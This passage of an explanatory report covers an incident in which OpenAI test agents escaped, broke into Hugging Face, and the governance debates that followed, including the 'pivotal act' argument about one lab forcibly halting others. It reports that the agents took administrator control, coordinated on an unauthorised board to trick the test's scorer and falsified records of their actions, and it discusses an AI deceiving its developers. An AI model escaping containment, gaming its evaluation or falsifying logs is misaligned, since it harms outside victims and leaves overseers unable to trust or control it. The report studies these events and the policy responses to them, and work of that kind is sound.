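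OpenAI didn't know either that it was responsible. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to strange activity in its research systems. On 20 July its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and told Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes this exchange as the moment OpenAI found out it was responsible.

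It isn't clear when Hugging Face first saw the server's name or how it interpreted it. A defender who found such a name during an attack might well have assumed that criminals had hijacked OpenAI's server. Asking OpenAI about it would have taken little effort and might have identified the agents sooner. But if Hugging Face had only asked whether OpenAI was attacking it, OpenAI would probably have said no in good faith.

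Schneier says that if the model had come from a Chinese company, the incident would have caused an international crisis. From 13 July until 20 July, Hugging Face could not rule out that it had come from one. If Hugging Face had retaliated against the most likely suspect, it would have been acting on a guess, because even the company responsible did not yet know that its model was behind the attack.

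Hugging Face was still sensible to publish before it had an answer. In the disclosure, it warned users to replace their access tokens and told other companies what kind of attack to look for. Publishing also gave the agents' owner a reason to come forward. It would have alerted a hostile attacker too, but Hugging Face had already shut the attacker out.

### What else Hugging Face could have done

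Hugging Face had options besides defending its own systems. Some would have had a wider effect, but they depended on other people or would have put them at risk.

| Option | Who decides | Who mainly bears the cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the agents from its own servers | Hugging Face | Hugging Face and its users |
| Warn the companies whose services the agents used | Those companies | Customers they wrongly cut off |
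| Report the attack | The police | People under suspicion |
| Seek an injunction | A judge | Anyone who relies on what the order seizes |
| Disrupt machines elsewhere | Hugging Face | The owners of those machines |

The best way to reach the agents outside Hugging Face's network would have been to warn the companies hosting their activity. The agents launched much of their attack from a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to anyone on the internet. They also stored files in an account on another service, belonging to a user whose credentials had leaked. Either company could have cut off the agents' use of its service without breaking into anything. A host still has to check such a warning, because an impostor could send a false one to shut down a rival.

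Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, though the date isn't public and the FBI declined to comment to Forlini. The police could hardly have stopped an attack that did most of its damage over one weekend. Their main advantage was that they could require hosts to identify their users.

An injunction would also have come too late for most of the attack. Even Microsoft, which had time to prepare, waited a day for its first order in the Amadey case. Hugging Face would have had to prepare its case from scratch on a weekend, against a defendant it could not name. It would also have had trouble deciding what to ask the court to seize. The agents passed messages through ordinary public websites, including text-sharing sites, and seizing those could have cut off innocent users, as Microsoft's seizure of No-IP's domains did. A lawsuit against unknown defendants might have been more useful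 after 13 July, because a judge could have let Hugging Face demand records from the hosts to identify the attacker.

American law forbids a victim to enter or damage other people's computers, even to stop an attack, so a defender may act only within its own systems. Hugging Face could delete the dataset on its site that the agents had used to send commands to its compromised machines. It could also block traffic from Modal, even though this might inconvenience Modal's other customers. It could not lawfully break into the program on Modal and disable it.

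That line seems right in this case. The customer who left the program open may have been careless, which on McMahan's account might make them slightly responsible, but not enough to justify wrecking their work. Modal had done nothing wrong. Its technology chief, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that the agents had not compromised the company's platform (quoted in Willison 2026). Attacking either would also have achieved little, because the agents used over a hundred disposable addresses and could have found another route. Hugging Face could also warn Modal, so breaking in would have failed the necessity test.

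If Hugging Face had correctly traced the attack to OpenAI and shut down the server there, OpenAI would have had less to complain about than a sincere developer like Birch. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged the agents' activity, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal system. OpenAI took the system offline and blocked the known weaknesses. It resumed testing on 7 July, and agents reached the internet the next day.

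These facts make OpenAI much more responsible than McMahan's careful driver, although it can reply that the agents got out through a flaw nobody had known about. But even a liable firm is protected from unnecessary harm, and an outsider would have struggled to pass the necessity test. OpenAI began shutting down the tests shortly after it investigated the alert of 19 July, and a phone call might have got it to start earlier. An outsider also couldn't have carried out the shutdown properly, since even OpenAI, with full access to its systems, did not find and shut down the last running version from the prototype's family until 29 July.

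The best argument for doing more is that Hugging Face had protected only itself. Shutting the agents out of its network did not stop OpenAI's tests, and on 19 July agents again gained control of parts of OpenAI's research systems. They could have attacked another company in the meantime. Hugging Face therefore had a strong reason to warn others quickly, but it could not end the danger because it didn't know where the tests were running until 20 July.

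### How OpenAI answered for the attack

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) publicly accepted that its models were responsible and credited Hugging Face with stopping them on its own infrastructure. A week later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had also used accounts on four other services. In its technical report, published on 26 August, OpenAI revealed much more, including the warnings in June and July, and conceded that some of the early signs could have led to a faster response.

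Wijk and colleagues published their investigation the same day. Two of them work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents mainly aimed to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, whereas OpenAI had said in July that the agents were looking for the test's answers.

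The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI had a good deal of control over their work. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, and the company could remove non-public information from their report, though they said they had noted any important cuts. Some of the evidence was also unreliable, because in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record of their actions, though only on a small scale.

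According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to have far more access and to be able to run the models involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Hugging Face could not grant any of this because the models, the staff and most of the records were at OpenAI.

OpenAI also decided for itself how much to pause. On 20 July it shut down the container service that its training relied on, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Some training later resumed under tighter security, but reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, stayed paused for two weeks on the latest models intended for release. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype. OpenAI lost research time to these measures, which went much further than anything Hugging Face could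 have imposed, but it could end them when it chose.

### Questions from Congress

On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to announce an investigation. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that he asked 16 questions and wanted answers and documents by 1 October. He called it "reckless" to continue testing after detecting rogue behaviour.

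Hawley relied heavily on the outside investigation, but the investigators did not determine when OpenAI became aware of the agents' behaviour, as MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) notes. OpenAI's own report is better evidence for his charge, because it describes the decision on 27 June to let the test continue. It also says that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not understand in early July how much the agents were communicating. Hawley's questions could help establish whether that was an ordinary mistake or something worse.

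Another senator, Democrat Chris Van Hollen, asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies information for assessing the risks of OpenAI's models. OpenAI responded to both senators by pointing to its investigation and published report, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) reports that members of the House of Representatives had already asked OpenAI to hand over its internal incident logs by 24 August, and that they received only some of them, a week late. One of the members, Greg Casar, complained that giving "hand-picked investigators" six days of supervised access was no substitute for releasing the records. Mother Jones doubted that Hawley would do much better. Unlike the outside investigators, though, Congress can subpoena evidence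 that a company would rather keep.

Hugging Face could ask for any of these inquiries, but it could not make OpenAI publish a report or admit outside investigators, or make prosecutors bring charges. Its own way to compel OpenAI was a civil lawsuit, in which it could demand documents, question OpenAI's staff under oath and seek payment for the clean-up. The federal computer crime law would be an awkward basis for a claim, because OpenAI's staff do not seem to have intended the break-in. A negligence claim would fit better, and OpenAI's decision to resume testing two days after finding a serious compromise would be useful evidence.

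In July Hugging Face chose to investigate the attack jointly with OpenAI, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for working with it. Cooperating probably produced answers faster than a lawsuit would have. It also left OpenAI free to decide what, if anything, to pay for the damage and when to resume testing.

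## The proposal that one AI laboratory should shut down the rest

Hugging Face could block OpenAI's agents from its servers, but it could not stop OpenAI's tests. A future AI developer might be able to stop the work of every other AI developer. Some people who fear that AI will cause human extinction think a developer with that ability should use it, and they call doing so a pivotal act.

### The argument for a pivotal act

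The term "pivotal act" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control. He first used it for any action that would make a large positive difference a billion years later. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost any intellectual work at least as well as people can. In his June 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that while only one or a few developers have AGI, one of them must use it to stop everybody else from building an AGI that kills everyone. His usual example is destroying the world's advanced AI chips, which he offers to show how powerful the AI would have to be, not as a plan.

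The idea appeals to people who think it is very hard to give an AI good values. An AI that does one job and then stops might be easier to make safe than one that looks after humanity's interests forever, and the job could give people more time to work on the harder problem.

Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, sets out an argument that he had heard from dozens of people:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its developers align it extremely carefully with human values.
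2. If the first group to build AGI builds it safely but lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone.
3. Therefore, the first group should use its AGI to shut down all the other projects, by force if necessary.

Force here includes hacking, destroying hardware, propaganda campaigns and threats, even if nobody gets hurt.

Alder wants to stop one product that it has tested, whereas a pivotal act would stop every project, including ones that the developer has never examined. The people running some of those projects might be as careful as the developer that stops them, so on McMahan's account they would be liable to very little harm. If the developer destroyed chips, it could also destroy those used by hospitals and weather forecasters, who are bystanders. A pivotal act therefore has to be justified as the lesser evil. If the alternative is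 extinction, it easily passes the proportionality test, and the dispute is mostly about necessity.

### Critch's reply

Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, accepts both premises, except that he would say the world, rather than the first group, lets other projects continue. This matters because the conclusion follows only if the first group alone can stop the others. A company on its way to AGI will probably develop other startling capabilities first. It can demonstrate them to neutral, influential people who had thought them impossible or harmless, and those people can help to regulate AI. The company then doesn't have to do everything by itself at the last minute.

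One reader replied to Critch that the people he was criticising weren't committing a fallacy but were much more pessimistic than he was about persuading global institutions. That seems right, because adding the premise that nobody else will stop the other projects in time repairs the argument. Critch has identified this assumption but hasn't shown that it is false.

He may also have conceded too much. Another reader asked why other projects had to stop if the first AGI was safe. Its developer could use it to protect people, for example by producing vaccines quickly, and could deter attacks by threatening to shut down any AI that tried to harm people. This would be much less intrusive than shutting down the other projects in advance. The same reader later admitted that a developer that spends time on safety may fall behind less cautious ones and lose the ability to protect anybody.

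Critch also objects to the plan's effects in the years before the act. A laboratory that intends to shut down its rivals has to hire people who can tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world, and other institutions will be reluctant to work with it. As it grows, its staff will know one another less well and may start to suspect colleagues who express ordinary opinions. If the laboratory gets a powerful tool, its staff will feel pressure to use it before competitors can shut them down or prepare a defence, and they are then likely to act rashly.

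The laboratory's rivals would also react, because people change jobs and news of its intention would spread. Other companies would fear for their property and perhaps for their employees' lives, since an attack on hardware could go wrong. Each would have more reason to reach AGI first and to take risks in doing so. The plan is meant to prevent a catastrophe, but it could make one more likely even if nobody carried it out.

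Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a conflict that starts when a private company halts someone else's technology. A robotics company destroys foreign spy drones at its site and then, without authorisation, attacks drone facilities in the country that sent them. The company's own government sends in the police. The executives, fearing for their lives, secretly launch a cyberattack on that government. The conflict spreads until another company releases a lethal pathogen and most people die. The story illustrates how a company that starts by defending itself can run out of safe ways to back down, though it isn't evidence that any of this is likely.

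Critch thinks humanity should develop tools to disable hardware, for use if an AGI escapes onto the internet or a country develops one recklessly, because they would do less damage than explosives. But he doesn't want AI developers planning to build these tools. If an AGI carried out the attack, or even designed it, it might also be deceiving its developers about its aims. Critch doesn't say who should hold the tools instead. Critch and Tsimerman also leave this open, though they point out that the power to prevent extinction has to exist somewhere.

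### Whether anyone else would act

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, answered that governments already have ideas for regulation and frightening demonstrations. Gain-of-function research has shown that virologists can make some viruses more dangerous, and the world has not banned it. Wentworth thought this research should have been easier to regulate than AI, because everybody understands plagues and no giant industry profits from the experiments. Yudkowsky told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first, and then they could discuss the much harder task of controlling AI.

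Governments have done slightly more to restrict virus research than this suggests. The American government paused funding for some of it from 2014 to 2017, and President Trump ordered another pause in May 2025. But a funding pause in one country doesn't stop private laboratories or other governments, and according to the second premise a single unsafe AI project would be enough to kill everyone. Governments might take AI more seriously than viruses if someone showed them that it could overthrow a government, though COVID-19 alarmed them badly and no worldwide ban on the virus research followed.

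The events of 2026 give each side some support. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that in April Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find security flaws in widely used software, some of them unnoticed for nearly two decades. The news led the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for the industry, much as Critch's argument would predict. But according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump refused when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for AI companies to slow down. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. So demonstrations have won governments' attention but have not persuaded the two most important ones to slow AI development.

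Critch's route also requires people inside the laboratories to be free to tell outsiders what they see. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to OpenAI's safety committees a week after the company fired them from its safety and alignment staff. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. The three said the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to work with outside experts in ways that had been normal. This is only their account, but if it is accurate, a laboratory can block Critch's route by itself, before any government has the chance to refuse.

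### Comparing the odds

Wentworth mainly objected that Critch had listed the problems with a unilateral act without asking whether they were worse than the problems of getting every major government to act together. He thought aiming for a unilateral act made success several orders of magnitude more likely, even allowing for others' reactions, and that this outweighed everything else. Critch replied that Wentworth was judging the act as if it came out of nowhere, when nobody could build a project capable of it without alarming other laboratories along the way.

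Planning a pivotal act can make extinction more likely even if it has a much better chance of stopping AI development than working through governments. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of extinction is 50% if nobody stops AI development and zero if somebody does. Working through governments has a 0.1% chance of success, so it leaves the risk at almost exactly 50%. Planning a pivotal act has a 10% chance of success, but it also causes fear and racing, which raise the risk to 60% if the plan fails. The overall risk is then 54%, because there is a 90% chance of failure followed by a 60% chance of extinction.

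If the plan had a 30% chance of success, the risk would fall to 42% and Wentworth would be right. On these figures, the plan breaks even at about a 17% chance of success. So he was right to ask for a comparison, but it has to include the damage done by a failed plan as well as the ratio between the two chances of success. Nobody knows how to estimate that damage with any confidence.

### A developer that finds itself able to act

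The blogger Scott Alexander looked for a position between the two. He agreed that founding a company to carry out a pivotal act was probably unwise. But he argued that if a developer happened to discover that its AI could stop all the others, it should infer that rivals are close behind and that regulation has failed, since regulation did not stop the developer itself. Alexander wanted a norm that good people in this position should use their AI to stop the others. He didn't expect the norm to cause racing, because people who care about humanity should be equally happy for another such person to get there first, and people who want power for themselves would ignore norms anyway.

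This only partly answers Critch. If everyone knows about the norm, every leading laboratory knows that a rival may shut it down, whatever the rival's founders intended. Developers also don't regard one another as equally good. Several leading laboratories exist partly because their founders didn't trust an earlier one with the technology.

Alexander was more worried about a developer that acted before it was sure of its own AI. He thought ordinary cost-benefit reasoning could handle this by comparing the risk of acting now with the risk that somebody else builds an unsafe AI during a delay. He asked whether there was any reason to expect developers to be systematically biased in this comparison. The unilateralist's curse is one such reason. Even if every developer is honest, the one that acts first is probably too confident in its own AI. Developers also have a motive to judge their own AI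 safe, because shutting down competitors would bring them a great deal of money and power.

Part of Alexander's scenario is no longer remote, because a laboratory whose model can find old, hidden flaws in widely used software may also be able to disrupt a competitor's computers. In America this would be a crime, just as it would be for the Ohio bank, and the August 2026 programme would not apply because it covers only foreign criminal groups. The laboratory also could not argue that it was driving out an intruder, as Hugging Face was. Such an attack wouldn't be a pivotal act in Yudkowsky's sense, because the competitor could restore its systems and carry on. The competitor would also have a new reason to attack first next time.

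### Holding off every government

If a laboratory destroyed the world's AI chips, governments everywhere would regard it as an enemy, and they could rebuild the chip factories in a more hostile world than before. To make the halt last, the laboratory would have to be able to defeat their armed forces or persuade all of them to give up AI, which would in effect make it a world government. An AI that could do all this safely would have to be very capable across many fields, which removes the main attraction of a pivotal act, that a limited AI could perform it.

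The laboratory might fail to shut down the others. Police in the country where it has its offices can arrive with a warrant. If the plan needs new machines, building them will take factories, suppliers and time, however intelligent the AI is.

Defenders reply that destroying chips is only an illustration, and that a real pivotal act would have to prevent rebuilding and might not anger governments at all. But Yudkowsky's own essay weakens this reply. He wrote that nobody had named an act weak enough for an AI to perform safely and strong enough to stop everyone else, and that this was because no such act exists.

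In June 2022 Critch suggested that many institutions and states could instead bring about the same result gradually. One of his examples was a worldwide network that would shut down equipment running rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked who would run this network, how they would monitor every computer, and what they would do to countries that refused. He said he talked about destroying chips to be frank about how frightening such measures are, and that vaguer proposals only sound gentler. This criticism is fair because any worldwide halt would need some coercion, but a body that governments set up together would not start out with all of them opposed to it.

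Others object that a handful of people should not decide humanity's future. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, addressed this objection in his October 2022 essay *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*. He agreed that it would be better for society as a whole to manage the arrival of AGI. Since society was not doing so, he thought preventing a catastrophe would fall to whoever happened to be able to do it. But he thought it morally imperative that this small group not go on to choose what the future looks like. In his view, its members should work out in advance how to end the danger without imposing their own values afterwards.

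This restraint would make a pivotal act less objectionable, but not legitimate. A long worldwide halt to AI is already a large choice about the future. It might deprive patients of medicines that AI would have helped discover. The group would also be accountable to nobody. Geary had to defend himself in court after he blew up the house in San Francisco, but a laboratory that could hold off every government could ignore any judge who ordered it to keep its promise.

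### What each side would accept

Critch and his opponents partly agree. Critch would allow somebody to shut down AI projects by force in an emergency. Yudkowsky said he would change how he spoke about pivotal acts if Critch got humanity to develop the shutdown tools he wanted.

| | Critch | Defenders of a pivotal act |
|---|---|---|
| Who may stop other projects | Someone other than an AI developer | Whoever is able to, if governments won't |
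| When | An AGI is out of control, or someone is building one recklessly | Others would otherwise build an unsafe AGI |
| What the developer must do first | Show its evidence to outsiders | Make sure that its own AI is safe |
| Planning in advance | Developers should not plan it | People should discuss it openly and seriously |

To meet these conditions as fully as possible, a developer would have to show governments its evidence and wait until they had clearly failed to act. It would also have to let someone else check that its AI was safe, ensure that the halt would last, and have a way to hand over control afterwards.

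These conditions are hard to meet together. If the developer shows its evidence and lets inspectors in, governments and rivals have time to prevent the shutdown. If it keeps its capabilities secret, nobody else can judge whether its AI is safe, and it can't claim that the authorities considered the evidence and refused to act. Even a developer that met all the conditions would not satisfy Critch, who wants somebody else to hold the power.

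### Slowing down by agreement

OpenAI once promised nearly the opposite of a pivotal act. In its Charter, which Willison dates to April 2018, it warned that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for safety precautions. According to the text in ETO AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, OpenAI committed that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

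OpenAI would need no special justification for keeping its promise to stop competing with another project and help it, because it would be stopping only itself. But OpenAI would decide whether that project had the right values and was close enough to success. The promise would work best if there were one clear leader and everybody else gave way. If OpenAI helped the leader while a third company carried on, the leader would have one fewer competitor but would still have a reason to hurry.

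It isn't clear whether the promise still stands. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, sets out five principles for OpenAI, and Euronews (2026) noted that they contain nothing about stepping aside. Altman wrote that OpenAI expects periods when it will have to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before it goes further. That is a weaker commitment, since OpenAI could collaborate with a rival while still competing with it. He said OpenAI would be open about changes to its principles, but he did not mention the Charter.

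In July 2026, employees of several companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. One version of their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,171 signatures, including those of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The signatories said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted to prepare for coordination and were not asking anyone to slow down yet.

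This is close to what Critch recommended, since people who see the danger early are asking others to help manage it. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, as Axios reported. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

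Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and called for slower progress now, which he said did not mean halting the training of models. He proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators employee-like access to check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Amodei expected some agreements between companies to need government support because of legal obstacles, most obviously competition law. He wanted companies to work on voluntary standards in the meantime (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

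Altman said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, also supported the proposal. But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) asked for legislation that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself. Amodei still thought that stopping or pausing AI was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He also denied that Anthropic was rushing to build safe AI before others could build unsafe AI. His denial is relevant because a company would have to win that race to carry out a pivotal act.

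By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praised the commitments by Anthropic and OpenAI but complained that neither was giving evaluators the full access it had promised, partly to protect its intellectual property. If he is right, this is a serious weakness, because a company that slows down needs to know whether its rivals have done the same.

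### Why each firm wants to stop second

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and uses a mathematical model to examine why coordination is so difficult.

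Two firms advance their technology at the same constant speed until they stop, and a firm that has stopped can't start again. A firm earns more when its own technology is better and less when its rival's is. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk depends only on how advanced the leading technology is. Using the technology carries no risk, so once both firms have stopped, they can keep earning money safely.

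Let π(x, y) be a firm's profit when its own technology is at level x and its rival's is at y. Let λ(t) be the rate at which disaster threatens when the leader is at level t. If the two firms are level, a firm that advances a little further increases its profit in proportion to the derivative of log π with respect to x. The model's critical point is the first level t at which

∂ log π(x, t)/∂x ≤ λ(t), evaluated at x = t.

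Beyond this point, the extra profit from pulling ahead is not worth the extra danger, even if the rival stands still. If each firm can immediately see what the other is doing, neither goes further, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see it stop and then prefer to stop too.

But rivalry can take both firms a long way before they reach that point. In one of the paper's examples, the firms compete for shares of a prize that becomes more valuable as technology improves. With one set of values, each unit of progress increases the value of the prize at a rate of 0.3, and a firm that is level with its rival also increases its share at a rate of 0.5 by moving ahead. The danger starts at a rate of 0.2 and grows exponentially. If the firms could bind themselves to stop together, they would count only the 0.3, because neither can gain share if both advance. They would stop at level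 1.0, after a 22% chance of disaster. Competing firms count the full 0.8, and in the outcome that Fudenberg and Koh plot, they stop at level 3.5, after a 78% chance of disaster. In every outcome the model allows for competing firms, the leader reaches at least level 1.9, where the chance is 44%. These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts about AI.

Axios describes the laboratories' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, no matter what the other does. In the model this is true only while the danger is low compared with the profits from progress. Once the danger is high enough, each firm would rather stop if the other stops too, so an agreement can hold without anyone punishing cheats. This fits what Hassabis and Amodei said in January. It also makes a slowdown more achievable than it would be in a prisoner's dilemma, provided that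 each company can see what the others are doing.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. The firm that stops first falls behind during the delay, and the danger keeps growing because its rival is still advancing. If the average delay is long enough, one possible outcome is that neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. If the average delay is short enough, both always stop eventually. But each prefers to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped, so they can pass the critical point while they wait.

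Trust matters as well, since a firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh examine this in a version of the model where it would be best for both firms to stop immediately. If trust is low, the firms always race until disaster strikes. At intermediate levels, they may either stop at once or race forever. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Faster news can make matters worse at intermediate levels of trust, because a firm loses little by waiting to see whether the other stops. If news becomes faster still, stopping at once becomes stable again. In *Import AI 468*, Clark concludes that companies will need tools to verify what their rivals tell them, and compares this to the control of nuclear weapons. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies that the evaluators would have to check.

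*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), a later paper by the same economists, lets firms slow down instead of stopping for good. In its model, safety research advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster can happen only when the leading firm's technology is ahead of it. A slower pace is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they release them. This is a problem for Musk's suggestion that companies continue their research but hold back the results, because rivals would find it harder to tell how far a company had got. And if the danger comes from development, as in *Racing to Ruin*, holding back a finished model would not reduce it.

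Neither model includes governments or lets one firm stop another by force. But a laboratory preparing a pivotal act would have to hide its capabilities, and its rivals would have good reason to think it would never stop voluntarily. In *Racing to Ruin*, such suspicion can lower trust to the point where the firms always race until disaster, which supports Critch's warning about intentions. A defender of pivotal acts can answer that if trust is already that low, no voluntary agreement will work and only force is left. The model doesn't measure how much AI companies actually trust each other. Altman's promise to match Anthropic's evaluators is some evidence that they trust each other enough to begin, but it will do little to build trust if the evaluators can't see enough to report whether a company has slowed down.

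## What changes when a state does the halting

Amodei and Altman can each promise to slow their own companies down, but neither can make the other keep his promise. A government can order every developer in its territory to stop and send the police to those that refuse. Most people would accept such an order more readily from a government than from Alder, and political philosophers have offered several reasons why.

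### Why enforcement usually belongs to the state

John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that if there were no state, everybody would have a right to enforce the moral law against people who broke it. He expected them to do it badly, because people go easy on themselves and their friends, and anger makes them punish others too hard. They would also lack a settled, known law, an impartial judge, and somebody strong enough to carry out the judge's decisions. They would therefore have good reason to hand enforcement to a common authority.

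Alder's main problem is that it competes with Birch, so it isn't an impartial judge. Locke saw that the same argument applies to rulers. A king who judges his own quarrels is as biased as anybody else and can do far more harm. State enforcement is therefore an improvement only if the officials who decide have no quarrel with the target, or if someone who has no such quarrel can overrule them.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick tried to show how agencies that people pay for protection could turn into a state without violating anybody's rights. In his account, clients may resist being punished under a procedure that is unreliable or has not been shown to be reliable, and their agency may resist on their behalf. Every agency has this right, but only the strongest can impose its own view of which procedures are reliable, so it ends up deciding who else may use force against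 its clients, much as a state does.

The strongest agency must then compensate the people it stops from enforcing their own rights. Nozick compared them to an epileptic whom others forbid to drive because he might cause an accident. He may never have hit anyone, so the people made safer by the ban must make up for the disadvantage it causes him, perhaps by paying for taxis. For the agency, the cheapest way to compensate people is usually to protect them itself. On this view, a state that forbids people to disable dangerous software themselves owes them protection, such as a regulator that can answer an urgent complaint in time.

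Locke and Nozick distrust private enforcers largely because such enforcers make mistakes. If Alder's tests were perfect and its motives pure, much of their case against it would disappear. Immanuel Kant's objection was that even well-meaning people wrong one another when each enforces a private opinion of what is right, because one person's will can't bind everybody else. On his view, Alder would need a public authority's permission even if it never made a mistake.

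### When the state can't or won't protect people

These arguments assume that the state does its job. Locke allowed a traveller to kill a highway robber who wanted only his coat, because the law could not arrive in time and could not give the traveller his life back. But if a thief had already escaped with everything the traveller owned, the traveller had to go to court, because a court could repair the loss. The deaths of 10,000 people are irreparable, so Alder meets one of Locke's two conditions. It meets the other, that the law cannot act in time, only if neither a judge nor the regulator can deal with the case before Friday.

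The case where a state could act but won't is harder. Locke thought people regained the right to use force if judges openly perverted justice to protect wrongdoers, but a state that declines to regulate a technology is usually doing nothing like that. Legislators may think that the technology is safe or that a rule would do more harm than good, and the people who lose the argument can try again, as Lord Hoffmann told protesters in *R v Jones*. The state has a weaker claim to obedience if no official has ever considered the danger, and a weaker one still if officials have hidden the evidence. Even then, the decision doesn't necessarily pass to whichever competitor is able to act.

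In early 2026, no American regulator had the job of deciding whether an AI model was safe to release. Anthropic chose on its own not to release Claude Mythos Preview widely. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* pointed out that no government could have stopped a wide release. Within two months, the American government had found a law it could use to stop one.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

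On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable was for the public and had strong safeguards against use by hackers. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred it from giving foreign nationals access to either model without a licence. The ban took effect immediately and covered people abroad, foreigners in the United States who were not permanent residents, and some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had deployed the recalled model to hundreds of millions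 of people. *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Maldonado, 2026) reports that British lawmakers noted that hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable when it was turned off.

The letter gave no details of the danger. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Describing the government's case, former White House AI adviser David Sacks said that the jailbreak could turn Fable into a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

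Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak that revealed a few minor software flaws. It later tested whether other models could do what Fable had done for Amazon's researchers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models found the same flaws, and all eight of the other models tested could, like Fable, write code showing how to exploit one of them. These are the company's own results, and outsiders couldn't compare them with the evidence behind the government's order because the government didn't publish it.

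### The law that Commerce used

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to firms that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It had never before used one to cut off foreigners everywhere from an AI model.

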